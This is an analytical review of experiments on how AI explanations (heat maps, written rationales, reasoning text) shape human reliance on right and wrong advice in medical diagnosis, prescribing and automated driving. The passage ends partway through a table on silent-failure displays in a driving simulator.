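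Each person saw 20 images with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers told them that each display used a different AI model, although the same classifier made all the predictions. They also doubled the pay of the top fifth of performers to encourage everyone to concentrate.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays when averaged over right and wrong advice. But when the AI was wrong, people who had only the written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both (p < 0.05 for each, before correction for multiple comparisons). The written explanation alone also made people agree with the AI more often overall, in 67.3% of cases compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays.

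The written rationales about moles were one-sided by design, but Kayser and colleagues trained their model on sentences from real radiology reports, in which radiologists express doubt and mention alternative diagnoses. The model's text still led people to accept wrong advice, so allowing for uncertainty in explanations may not be enough to prevent overreliance.

Three experienced radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. When the written explanation was relatively accurate but the diagnosis was wrong, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was poor, people with text were 6.6 points more accurate than those with a heat map. They seem to have trusted the written explanations whether or not they were good, much as the public did with explanations of moles.

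A poor heat map, by contrast, made people more doubtful, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. People did best with text and a heat map together, but only when the explanations were accurate for right diagnoses and inaccurate for wrong ones. In those cases, they were 6.3 points more accurate than people with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than those with text alone. A hospital can't ensure that every wrong diagnosis comes with a bad explanation, so this gain depends on the model. Adding a heat map will help much less if the model often gives accurate descriptions in support of wrong diagnoses.

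Participants preferred text alone, although other displays helped them more. Nearly 78% ranked it first or second out of four, and they judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, even though the two were equally accurate. A hospital that asked its staff to choose a display would probably end up with text alone. Its staff would also spend a little more time on each image, since participants took 42.8 seconds with text and 36.0 seconds with no explanation.

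### Primary care doctors and medical students

More experienced clinicians might be harder to mislead. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors the same four displays they had tested on the public. The doctors, who had been in practice for six years on average, each saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Most showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea or a rare skin lymphoma. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

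This was a hard task. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and their three diagnoses included the right one in 16.1%. The table shows how many percentage points each figure rose with AI.

| Display | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis among three |
|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar cases | +21.0 | +43.8 |
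| Written rationale | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Zewe's report that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone holds for their first diagnosis, but the heat map came out ahead when all three diagnoses were counted. The differences in the first column could also be due to chance. Compared with the prediction alone, the effect of adding the written rationale could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 21 points to a gain of four.

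Wrong advice barely affected the doctors. Their accuracy on those cases changed by 0 to 2.1 points, depending on the display, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In the published article's abstract, which appears in Stanford University's *All Publications*, the researchers describe experienced doctors as resilient and as "benefiting irrespective of the AI model's accuracy". But the figures show no clear benefit from wrong advice, and the resilience may be due in good part to the difficulty of the task.

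Doctors who were right only 11.5% of the time had few correct answers for wrong advice to change. About half of the doctors answered before seeing the advice, and each saw two or three wrong diagnoses from the AI. If they did as badly on those images as on the rest, they started with only about 22 correct answers that the AI's mistakes could have changed, or five or six for each display. With so few, the experiment could easily miss a serious problem.

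Accuracy also doesn't capture a switch from one wrong diagnosis to another. Suppose a doctor mistakes Lyme disease for a fungal infection, and the AI suggests eczema. If the doctor changes the answer to eczema, they have followed wrong advice, but their accuracy stays at zero. The three answer boxes could also hide harm, because a doctor could add the AI's suggestion without removing their own diagnosis.

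Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from difficulty by giving the same task to 320 medical students. They again counted as deferential anyone who was wrong every time the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among people who rated themselves more knowledgeable about skin disease. Both groups saw the same difficult images, so the task alone can't explain the difference between doctors and students.

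But this measure has the same flaw as it did with the public, since people who know little dermatology can count as deferential even if they ignore the AI. Doctors could therefore look more independent than students simply because they know more. The comparison shows that people with more expertise gave better answers when the AI was wrong, but not that doctors are better at resisting persuasion.

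Besides medical knowledge, scores on three short reasoning puzzles were linked to deference. The share of people who were deferential fell by 4.4 percentage points with each extra point scored (p < 0.001). In one puzzle, a patch of mould doubles in size every day and covers a whole loaf on day 40, and people have to say when it covered half the loaf. The correct answer is day 39, though day 20 is tempting. People who check their first impressions in this way may also be more inclined to check an AI, although the same flaw in the measure applies here.

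Written rationales did have one apparent benefit for doctors. Among those who read them, confidence correlated fairly well with accuracy (0.49), while among doctors working without AI the two were barely correlated (0.08). The pattern held even when the AI was wrong, the reverse of what happened with the public. Doctors who recognize when they are unsure can order a test or refer the patient to a dermatologist. The result needs repeating, though, because the higher correlation appears to be based on only about 26 doctors, given the reported statistics.

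### What expertise protects against

In an interview with Zewe, Xu attributed the difference between doctors and the public to how they use an explanation. He said doctors have usually formed a view of the case and can test the AI's reasons against what they have learned, while lay people build their view from the explanation. This is probably true of doctors looking at a familiar disease, but in his own experiment the diagnosis doctors had in mind was wrong almost nine times out of ten.

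The doctors' response to correct advice also suggests another explanation, which is underreliance. Even with AI, their first diagnosis was right only about 33% of the time, although the AI was right about 79% of the time. Doctors who are slow to accept any advice will avoid some of the AI's mistakes but also pass up many of its correct diagnoses. This can look like good judgement if we count only the cases where the AI was wrong.

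Spitzer's radiologists are better evidence that expertise can protect people from an AI's mistakes, although those who had the list followed most of its wrong diagnoses. The other two groups with AI, one given a short answer and the other a full chain of thought, could clearly tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. They accepted more than eight in ten of the right ones and rejected about seven in ten of the wrong ones. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that they relied mostly on their own knowledge of the cases. Such expertise should help most in unusual cases. Xu and colleagues found that people tended to do better than the AI on images with atypical symptoms or unexpected features, while the AI tended to do better where the signs of disease were subtle.

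Clinical knowledge gives less protection against a wrong diagnosis when the explanation describes the X-ray accurately. The doctors and students in *Fool Me Once?* could check whether a described feature was on the X-ray, but finding it there made a wrong diagnosis look better supported. To reject the advice, they also had to know which other conditions could produce the same feature and why one of those was more likely, which takes more specialised training.

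Medical knowledge also gives little protection against a fault in the model itself. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment knew enough to make almost three-quarters of their judgements correctly when they worked alone. Their accuracy still fell by about nine percentage points when they saw a biased model's predictions with heat maps. Training clinicians to recognise a model's shortcuts might help, but none of these experiments tested it.

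Explanations may have the greatest potential to both help and harm clinicians who are not specialists in the task. Kayser and colleagues cite *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) as evidence that visual explanations improve these doctors' diagnoses, though the benefit described in the title comes from correct advice. Generalists are also likely to use these systems, especially in places with few radiologists or dermatologists, where there may be no specialist to catch a mistake they miss.

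## Why does an explanation persuade even when the advice is wrong?

The participants in *Fool Me Once?* had training in reading chest X-rays, yet they handled the AI's wrong diagnoses worse with a written explanation than with a heat map. This may be because they were applying a rule that works well with people. Someone who is unsure of an answer tends to hesitate and hedge, so a good explanation often signals a good answer. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* that this rule fails with language models, which can write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers.

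### Reasons for right and wrong prescriptions

Khanna and colleagues tested the idea with 257 medical students at a large teaching hospital in China. Each student answered 15 multiple-choice questions about which of five drugs to prescribe. The advice came from GPT-4o, which had correctly answered 73.4% of the full bank of 817 questions. The students averaged 61.7% on a short test from the same bank, so most of them could gain from good advice.

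The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups of about 64. Two groups saw GPT-4o's answer alone, and two also saw its reasons. Within each pair, one group saw a single recommended drug and the other saw two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%.

For each question, the students divided 100 points among the five drugs by how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw the advice and divided the points again. Accuracy here means the share of points on the right drug. The students earned more money by reporting their beliefs honestly and accurately.

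| GPT-4o's advice | Accuracy without reasons | Accuracy with reasons | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between individual students, the gain was 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 8.5) and the loss was 4.4 points (0.3 to 8.6). The gain is better established than the loss, because the interval for the loss nearly reaches zero.

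An undated draft of the paper, Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives different figures in its abstract, a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. It is evidently the earlier version, since it still has unfilled table references and a section marked "OLD". Its results table also gives 6.3 and 4.9, so those are the figures to use.

Adding reasons to wrong advice did the most harm to students who had initially favored the right drug. Before seeing GPT-4o's wrong recommendation, these students had put about 80% of their points on the right drug. That share fell to 35.7% after a recommendation alone and to 21.3% after one with reasons, so the recommendation itself accounted for about three times as much of the drop as the reasons did. When GPT-4o was right, students who had initially favored a wrong drug benefited most, putting 88.4% of their points on the right drug with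 reasons and 74.6% without.

This pattern seems to conflict with Xu's comment about his skin-image study, quoted by Zewe, that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled. But wrong advice can lower accuracy only by changing a right answer. Students who know more start with more right answers, so they will tend to lose more accuracy even if they are no easier to persuade.

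Reasons also made the students more certain. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty by how students spread their points over five drugs, from 0.2 for an even spread to 1 for all the points on one drug. After wrong advice, average certainty was 0.840 without reasons and 0.886 with them.

### How the model works

Khanna and colleagues explain their results with a modified version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. In an invented example, a student gives the drug that the AI is about to recommend a 10% chance of being right, a second drug 80%, and the other three 10% combined. The student's odds on the recommended drug are then 10 to 90.

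The AI names the right drug 73% of the time. Under the model's assumption that the AI's errors fall equally on the four wrong drugs, it names each one 6.75% of the time. The AI is therefore about 10.8 times as likely to recommend a drug when that drug is right as when it is wrong (0.73 ÷ 0.0675). By Bayes' rule, the student should multiply the odds that the recommended drug is right by 10.8, which raises the probability from 10% to 55%.

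If the reasons are equally good for right and wrong answers, they carry no further information, and the student should stay at 55%. In the model, however, the student multiplies the odds a second time, by a persuasiveness weight:

updated odds = starting odds × 10.8 × exp(λq)

Here q is how good the explanation seems, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ (lambda) is how strongly the reader responds to good explanations. The exponential function, exp, sets the weight to 1 when either number is zero and increases it as they rise. With λ = 1 and q = 0.7, the weight is about 2, and belief in the recommended drug rises to 71%.

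The recommendation lowers the student's belief in the second drug from 80% to 40%, and the reasons lower it further to 26%. The reasons help if the recommended drug is right, but mislead the student if the second drug is right. The real averages for students in this position were close, at about 80%, 36% and 21%. This only weakly supports the model, because a different choice of λ and q would have given a different result.

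As a stronger test, Khanna and colleagues used each student's change of mind to estimate how accurate the student thought GPT-4o was. When GPT-4o was right, the average estimate was 83.9% without explanations and 88.2% with them. When it was wrong, the averages were 75.8% and 79.2%. The abstract reports that students overestimated the AI's accuracy by 15.2 points with explanations, but they already overestimated it by 10.9 points without them. After wrong advice, the increase came entirely from the groups that saw probabilities, a pattern the model does not predict.

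Khanna and colleagues also conclude that reasons made students worse at telling good advice from bad. Their evidence is that reasons increased the shift towards the recommended drug by 7.7 points when the advice was wrong and by only 2.3 when it was right. But their own model predicts a difference like this even if this ability does not change. Students are likely to start closer to GPT-4o's answer when it is right, so reasons can shift them less. In the model, a persuasiveness weight of 2 adds 16 points for a student who starts at 10%, but only 2 for one who starts at 70%, because the recommendation alone has already moved the second student to 96%.

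The model's central assumption is that explanations seem equally good, on average, whether the answer is right or wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* allows a rough check. In that experiment, people judged answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 to hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. One group of 25 people also saw DeepSeek R1's full reasoning text.

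People in this group accepted 86.7% of the AI's answers when they found the reasoning helpful for understanding how it had reached them, and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. The published rates imply that about 55% of the answers with reasoning they found helpful were right, compared with 44% of the others. People therefore treated helpfulness as a stronger sign of accuracy than it was, much as the model predicts. However, they rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called the reasoning unhelpful because they already doubted the answer.

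### How accurate must the AI be for reasons to help?

If reasons help when the AI is right and harm when it is wrong, their overall effect depends on how often it is right:

net effect = (AI's accuracy × gain) − (AI's error rate × loss)

For the medical students, the net effect is 0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9, or about +3.3 points. The effect is zero when the AI's accuracy equals the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. When the AI is less accurate than that, explanations make people less accurate overall.

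The same calculation applies to the public's judgements of skin images. Compared with a bare recommendation, the written rationale that Xu and colleagues tested added 4.8 points to the gain from correct advice and 6.5 points to the loss from wrong advice. The rationale is therefore better than the bare recommendation only if the classifier is right more than about 57.5% of the time.

The last row of the table comes from a different group in the exam-problem experiment, who saw an argument for the AI's answer that a second model had written afterwards. The baseline in each row is the AI's answer alone.

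| Explanation | Extra gain when AI is right | Extra loss when AI is wrong | AI's accuracy in the experiment | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for prescriptions, medical students | 6.3 | 4.9 | 73.4% | 43.8% |
| Written rationale for skin images, public | 4.8 | 6.5 | 83.3% | 57.5% |
| Argument for exam answers, high-school graduates | 13.6 | 3.8 | 50.0% | 21.8% |

The AI was more accurate than the break-even point in all three experiments, so the explanations raised average accuracy in each, even though they made people accept or follow wrong answers more often. The formula also helps reconcile studies that seem to disagree. If the classifier had been wrong on half the skin images, the same two effects would have produced a net loss of almost one point instead of a gain of 2.9.

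These thresholds are rough. If the extra loss for the skin images were 14 points, the upper end of its confidence interval, the break-even point would rise to about 75%.

The calculation also treats every answer as equally important. In both medical experiments, reasons would do more harm than good overall if each answer they made wrong did about four times as much harm as each answer they corrected did good.

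Another assumption is that the gain and the loss stay fixed as the AI becomes more accurate, but the model of Khanna and colleagues implies that they change. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the student who started at 10% would reach 80% after the recommendation alone, and the same persuasive reasons would add only 9 points instead of 16. Better systems may also make subtler mistakes and write more convincing reasons for them. The break-even point can therefore be used to compare experiments, but a hospital could not safely use it to predict how its own staff would respond to a new system.

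Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable balance in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. In their randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, misleading explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. If the gain from correct explanations were zero, explanations would do more harm than good unless the AI was always right. But a trial of this size could miss a gain of a few points, which would be enough to greatly lower the AI accuracy above which explanations help on balance.

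### Do readers weigh the reasons or just notice them?

Readers may take the presence of any explanation as a sign that the system is competent, rather than judging how good each explanation is, as they do in the model. This account fits a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right.

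If the mere presence of reasons is enough to persuade people, their confidence in the AI should rise before they read them. Khanna and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked students, before each piece of advice, how much more certain they expected it to make them. On a scale from 0 (expecting to learn nothing) to 1 (expecting to become completely certain), students who were due to receive reasons scored 0.815 and the others 0.782 on the questions that GPT-4o got right. The difference is small, and the students who scored higher had already read reasons for earlier questions, so the content of those reasons, rather than their presence, may have raised their expectations.

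The account also implies that bad reasons should persuade people as well as good ones do. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite evidence that an explanation can raise trust even when its content is random. But primary evidence from the exam problems suggests that bad reasons persuade less, since people accepted 57.3% of the answers when they saw no explanation and only 35.6% when they found the reasoning unhelpful. Poor heat maps likewise made the participants in *Fool Me Once?* more doubtful. People do seem to respond to how good an explanation looks to them, but that is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

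Lack and colleagues suggest why step-by-step text might be especially persuasive. Phrases such as "I revise that assumption" make a program seem able to think, and therefore able to make a judgement on the reader's behalf. They do not claim that this is enough to make people defer, since people ignore each other's opinions all the time. Readers defer when they also believe that the system knows more than they do. They may then let its conclusion replace their own weighing of the evidence, as patients often do with a doctor they trust.

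Lack and colleagues argue that AI training should caution people against asking models for their reasons, but they do not test how readers behave. In the exam-problem experiment, seeing DeepSeek R1's full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0% but barely changed acceptance of wrong answers (54.2% without it, 54.0% with it). That study's abstract describes reasoning text as persuasive regardless of correctness, but these figures do not support that for wrong answers.

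People accepted 58.0% of wrong answers when they saw the argument that a second model wrote afterwards, slightly more than when they saw the full reasoning. They also found the argument helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning, although it had played no part in producing the answer. A polished argument may therefore mislead people more than text that looks like thinking, but with only 25 people in each group, the difference in wrong answers accepted could easily be chance.

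### The cost of checking

People may also accept wrong advice because checking it is too much work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) describes overreliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit.

Their experiments varied both sides of that comparison. When the task was hard to do alone, people used the explanations and overrelied on the AI less than when they saw only its prediction. Overreliance rose when the researchers made the explanations harder to understand, and fell when they offered a bonus for doing the task well. People were also willing to give up money for an AI whose explanations were easier to understand.

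In these experiments an explanation could make the advice easier to check, but readers can also rely on a fluent explanation instead of checking. The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues shows how this might happen. Participants could click to open the documents behind the AI's verdict, and most named those documents as their most useful source of information. But they used the documents less when they also had a written explanation.

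Participants went back to the documents when an explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, and those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. This is only a correlation, but the pattern would be risky in practice, because a convincing explanation of a wrong answer gives a trusting reader no reason to check the documents.

Even a little effort seems to put people off checking sources. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people opened at least one of an AI's linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Links can also reassure people who never open them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and other research in which citations raised trust even when they gave the answer little support.

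The effort of checking advice cannot fully explain why people follow it when it is wrong. Written explanations misled the participants in *Fool Me Once?* even though they spent longer on them and could earn double pay. The medical students also earned more for accurate answers. Neither experiment compared different pay rates, so higher pay might have reduced mistakes, but extra effort is of little use to people who cannot verify the answer.

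### Checking the facts but not the conclusion

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. An accurate account of how the AI reached the answer is not enough. The paper adds that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation, which would account for the many experiments in which explanations failed to help.

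One of GPT-4o's explanations shows the problem. The students had to choose a drug to correct the blood fats of a 68-year-old man who had had a heart attack. GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being right and fenofibrate 30%. Its explanation correctly described his LDL cholesterol as above target and his triglycerides, another blood fat, as far too high. It also described atorvastatin as working mainly on LDL cholesterol and fenofibrate as working mainly on triglycerides.

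A student can confirm both laboratory values in a few seconds, but the values give a reason to prescribe either drug. The answer depends on which problem to treat first, and the explanation states without support that drugs like atorvastatin should have priority. A student who already knows the treatment rule can check this claim but hardly needs the explanation. For everyone else, the correct laboratory values make the whole text look reliable.

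People can do much better when they can check each step. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems written by OpenAI's GPT-5, after planting a single error in some of the solutions. With plain step-by-step text, people picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time. They wrongly reported an error in only 7.7% of the correct solutions.

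The layout made a large difference. When the text set out a plan before carrying it out, people found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and reported errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions. Yet this was the most popular format, with 26% of the votes compared with 22% for plain steps. People's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them, as with the doctors and students who liked text without a heat map.

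Each person judged only one solution in each format, so every percentage rests on fewer than 50 judgements. Participants also had to look for errors, which most readers of medical advice don't do. Even so, the result shows that written reasons do not always hide mistakes. It also fits the exam-problem experiment, where people with some scientific schooling gained from seeing the AI's reasoning.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further than Fok and Weld by proposing that experts test and certify AI systems' outputs instead of trying to explain them to users afterwards. From certification, a doctor would learn how often a system is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

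When people cannot verify an answer, following a more accurate adviser may be the best they can do. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and by the strategy behind it. A student who is right 62% of the time is using a sound strategy when they follow an AI that is right 73% of the time, even though some of its answers will be wrong. In the prescribing experiment, students who put every point on GPT-4o's first choice would have scored about 73%. The two groups that saw reasons scored 72.1% and 70.4%, and the two that did not scored 68.1% and 67.7%. Reasons brought the students closer to copying GPT-4o, which raised their average accuracy but made them worse on the questions it got wrong.

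## Do explanations make people trust a self-driving car more?

Passengers can't check a driverless car's decisions, just as the students couldn't check GPT-4o's answers, and they won't get in unless they trust it. In most experiments, people say they trust an automated car more when it explains its actions. Few of these experiments tested whether the extra trust was justified, which matters most when the person inside still has to catch the car's mistakes.

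### Before or after the car acts

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look who's talking now*, put 32 licensed drivers in a simulator built around a real Nissan. The simulated car drove itself at Level 4. Participants sat in the driver's seat, but the researchers told them that they could not take the wheel in automated mode and that the car could drive as well as an average person.

Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three surprises in each, such as a police car approaching from behind. The car always responded sensibly. On one drive it said nothing. On another, a voice gave the reason and the action seven seconds in advance, as in "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." On a third, the voice explained within a second after the car acted. On the fourth, the voice gave the reason and asked for permission, as in "Unclear lane lines, reroute?"

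People rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each drive. They trusted the car most when it explained its actions beforehand, significantly more than when it said nothing (p = 0.013), explained afterwards (p = 0.018) or asked permission (p = 0.04). They also liked the car that explained beforehand more than the silent one. But when the researchers averaged trust across the drives with explanations before and after the action, it was not significantly higher than on the silent drive (p = 0.48).

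At the end, participants ranked the four drives by how much they had trusted the car. This time the car that asked permission ranked about as high as the one that explained in advance, and both ranked above the other two. The rating scale covered qualities such as competence and reliability, and people judged the car that asked permission to be less intelligent than the one that explained in advance. They may still have ranked it highly because they could say no.

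Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the drives. Neither could have fallen much, since anxiety averaged only 2.6 out of 7 and workload 3.5 out of 20, and participants were in a simulator, where they could not get hurt.

Du and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed because their explanations came at different times. Explanations had favourable effects in experiments where they came before the car acted, including those of Koo and colleagues. In a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues, drivers learned the reason for a takeover request only after the car had made it. These drivers felt that they understood the system better, but their trust did not rise significantly.

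The evidence on timing has a weakness, because each drive had different surprises. In the drive with advance explanations, the car slowed for an oversized vehicle. In the drive with later explanations, it changed lanes to avoid a truck that had stopped abruptly. If the lane change felt more dangerous, people might have trusted the car less regardless of when the explanation came.

The experiment also can't show whether explanations make trust more accurate. This car never made a mistake, so any increase in trust was justified. An explanation that made people trust every car more, good or bad, would have produced the same result.

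### What a reason adds

The messages in Du's experiment stated the car's reasons and actions together, so the experiment could not separate their effects. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, came closer with 270 people who watched short videos online. Each person saw an automated car follow another vehicle, change lanes or brake in an emergency, and watched the scene three times with different messages. One message gave only the car's status or decision, which is close to an action message. Another added a reason in neutral language, and the third gave the same reason with soothing, empathetic words.

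Both kinds of reason raised trust and made the drive seem less risky. On a five-point scale, perceived risk fell by 0.25 with neutral reasons and by 0.34 with soothing ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Soothing reasons reliably did better than neutral ones only on how positive people felt, by 0.18 points. The abstract's claim that emotional explanations did better "across multiple dimensions" is therefore true mainly compared with giving no reason.

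Giving reasons did not make people more willing to use such a car (p = 0.28). In Lee and See's terms, it seems to have affected their attitude but not their intention. People were also no more satisfied with the messages that gave reasons (p = 0.76).

Participants were more satisfied with the car's messages, whatever the style, when it braked hard or changed lanes than when it followed another vehicle. Jin and colleagues interpret this to mean that people want more information when the risk is higher. But their analysis appears to treat 810 ratings as coming from 810 people, although each person gave three. Because different people saw each scene, this would make differences between scenes look more certain than they are. It matters less when comparing message styles, because everyone saw all three and the mistake would tend to hide differences between them.

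Language models can now write such explanations during a drive. *What's Happening* (2025) tested a system that combined a map, a bird's-eye view and text with spoken answers from a language model. The system raised passengers' trust by just over 8% on average and by up to 30% in ordinary surroundings. The gain must have been below average in some situations, perhaps those where passengers most need reassurance. Because the system combined several features, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the language model.

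### Passengers on real roads

Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, note that research on how people accept automated cars relies largely on surveys, simulators and "Wizard of Oz" tests, in which a person secretly acts as the machine. Two studies have tested displays on real roads, with conflicting results.

Kim, Yeo and colleagues (*What and When to Explain?*, 2023) used mixed reality to add graphics to passengers' view from a real vehicle. Some displays showed what the car had detected, others showed the system's "attention" (the parts of the scene that most influenced its processing), and others showed both. Showing what the car had detected increased trust, perceived safety and awareness of the surroundings without adding to mental effort. Those displays gave no reasons, so reasons may help but do not seem essential.

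*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) reports that passengers preferred explanations in risky moments to constant ones. The study used a "wizard" experimenter, so these passengers may not have been judging a truly driverless car.

*Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users' Trust and Riding Comfort* (Xie, Wang and He, 2025) found no such benefit in a commercial driverless taxi in Guangzhou, China. The 16 participants, who had never ridden in an automated vehicle, each took two half-hour rides at least three days apart. On one ride, a screen in front of the passenger showed the car's planned path and the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights it had detected. On the other, the researchers covered that part of the screen.

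The display made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.3) or to how predictable the car seemed (p = 0.6). But passengers had little reason to look at it. They were watching documentaries on the same screen, and their pay depended partly on how well they answered questions about the films. An experimenter reminded them to go back to the video if the traffic outside distracted them. Many passengers in real taxis are similarly occupied with their phones, but we can learn little from this study about how the display affects someone who is paying attention to it.

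Xie and colleagues conclude that such a display may be optional for trust. That is a lot to conclude from an experiment that had 16 participants, most of them students, and could reliably detect only large effects. They also note that the display showed where the car was going but not why, and that the taxi drove smoothly throughout, so passengers had few puzzling manoeuvres to ask about.

The ride itself increased trust. After their first trip, passengers' trust had risen by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.88), with or without the display. Just before the second trip, it was still 0.38 points above where it had started, and the second trip did not raise it significantly further.

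Passengers' experience of how a car drives seems a better basis for trust than a display, but half an hour without a mistake is weak evidence that the car is safe. Even mediocre human drivers usually go much longer than that without a crash.

### Do people stop watching when the car shows more?

A driver who may have to take over can't safely watch a documentary the way a passenger can. A common worry is that a display showing what the car is doing will make it seem so competent that drivers stop checking it. *From Black Box to Transparency* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that hiding information can also make people disengage.

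The 29 participants took three simulated city drives of about three minutes each and could press a brake pedal at any time. The first version of the car showed only the road. The second added ordinary information, such as speed and navigation. The third also drew the car's path for the next ten metres on the windscreen and displayed what its cameras and laser sensors detected. Each drive included two surprises, a vehicle that suddenly slowed down and a pedestrian who stepped on to a crossing.

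According to the abstract, the richest display raised perceived usefulness by 28.5%, but the results section doesn't support this. The average usefulness scores there are 3.1 out of 5 with no display, 4.3 with the standard display and 3.6 with the richest. The standard display therefore did best, and no two scores give a rise of 28.5%. In the discussion, as in the abstract, the richest display did best, so the labels may be swapped in one part of the paper. Either way, people found the car more useful with a display than without one.

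The researchers describe the result as an increase in "functional trust", but their questionnaire had two statements about usefulness, two about ease of use, and none about whether people trusted the car.

The evidence about complacency comes from eye tracking. People's eyes made fewer jumps within the monitored areas when the car had no display than when it had the standard one. Li and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal, in which people stop trying to follow what the automation is doing. If they are right, transparency doesn't always make people complacent, since they were least engaged without a display, and designers could not keep drivers alert simply by removing it.

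The data have other possible explanations. People may have moved their eyes less in the car without a display because there was less inside it to look at. The paper's own guide to its measures also links fewer eye movements with more trust, not with withdrawal. And people's eyes rested on the scene for less time in total with the richest display than with the standard one. The researchers connect this with earlier evidence that people monitor automation less when they trust it more. The richest display may therefore have led to some of the relaxation that critics fear.

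People's pupils were also about 15% smaller with the richest display, which the researchers take as a sign of lower mental effort. But pupils shrink in brighter light too, so light from the added graphics could have caused the difference.

Braking was a more direct measure of reliance. About 38% of participants braked at least once with either no display or the standard one, compared with 28% with the richest display, a difference of three people. None of the differences in braking was statistically significant (p = 0.35 for how often people braked).

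The researchers did not program the car to fail in either surprise event, so relaxing had no bad consequences and people who braked were not correcting a planned mistake. The experiment therefore did not test whether a display helps people notice when the car has missed something.

### Drivers who have to take over

*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a dataset from a simulator study with 64 people, compares a basic display with an explanatory one for drivers taking back control of a Level 3 car. Its description reports both trust ratings and measurements of how people drove.

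Drivers took over about equally fast with either display, whether the takeover was planned (p = 0.30) or unplanned (p = 0.34). But with the explanatory display, their steering angle varied 58% less and the car's sideways speed varied 46% less. This steadier driving could improve safety, since a driver who takes the wheel promptly can still swerve out of the lane.

Drivers with the explanatory display rated their trust and perceived safety higher before, during and after the task than drivers with the basic display did. The differences were very large, at more than 1.4 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average driver with the explanatory display would have trusted the car more than about 92% of drivers with the basic display did.

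According to the description, the explanations may have worked by "calibrating appropriate trust". To show that, the researchers would have to find that trust rose when the car could cope and fell when it was about to reach its limits. They report higher trust in every phase, which could just as easily be overtrust. Drivers may have steered more steadily simply because they had a better idea of what was ahead when they took the wheel. Steadier steering is also weak evidence about reliance, because it measures how well people drove after the car had handed over control, not whether they would have noticed a problem by themselves.

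### More trust in a car that keeps failing

A Level 2 driver has to notice problems without being asked. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 experienced drivers in a simulator. Each faced six "silent failures", in which the car gave no warning and did not respond to a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The drivers had practised on one such failure beforehand, so they knew the car could make mistakes.

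A quarter of the drivers had no extra display. The others saw graphics over the road ahead that drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, showed its planned path, or did both. A driver who understood the graphics could spot a failure, because a pedestrian the car had missed would have no box around them, or the planned path would run straight into them.

After each event, drivers rated their trust and their situation awareness, meaning how well they had noticed their surroundings and anticipated what would happen next. The table compares each display with no display. Trust scores ranged from 0 to 91 and averaged 46, while awareness scores went up to 7 and averaged 5.2.

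| Display | Trust | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | No reliable difference | +0.6 |
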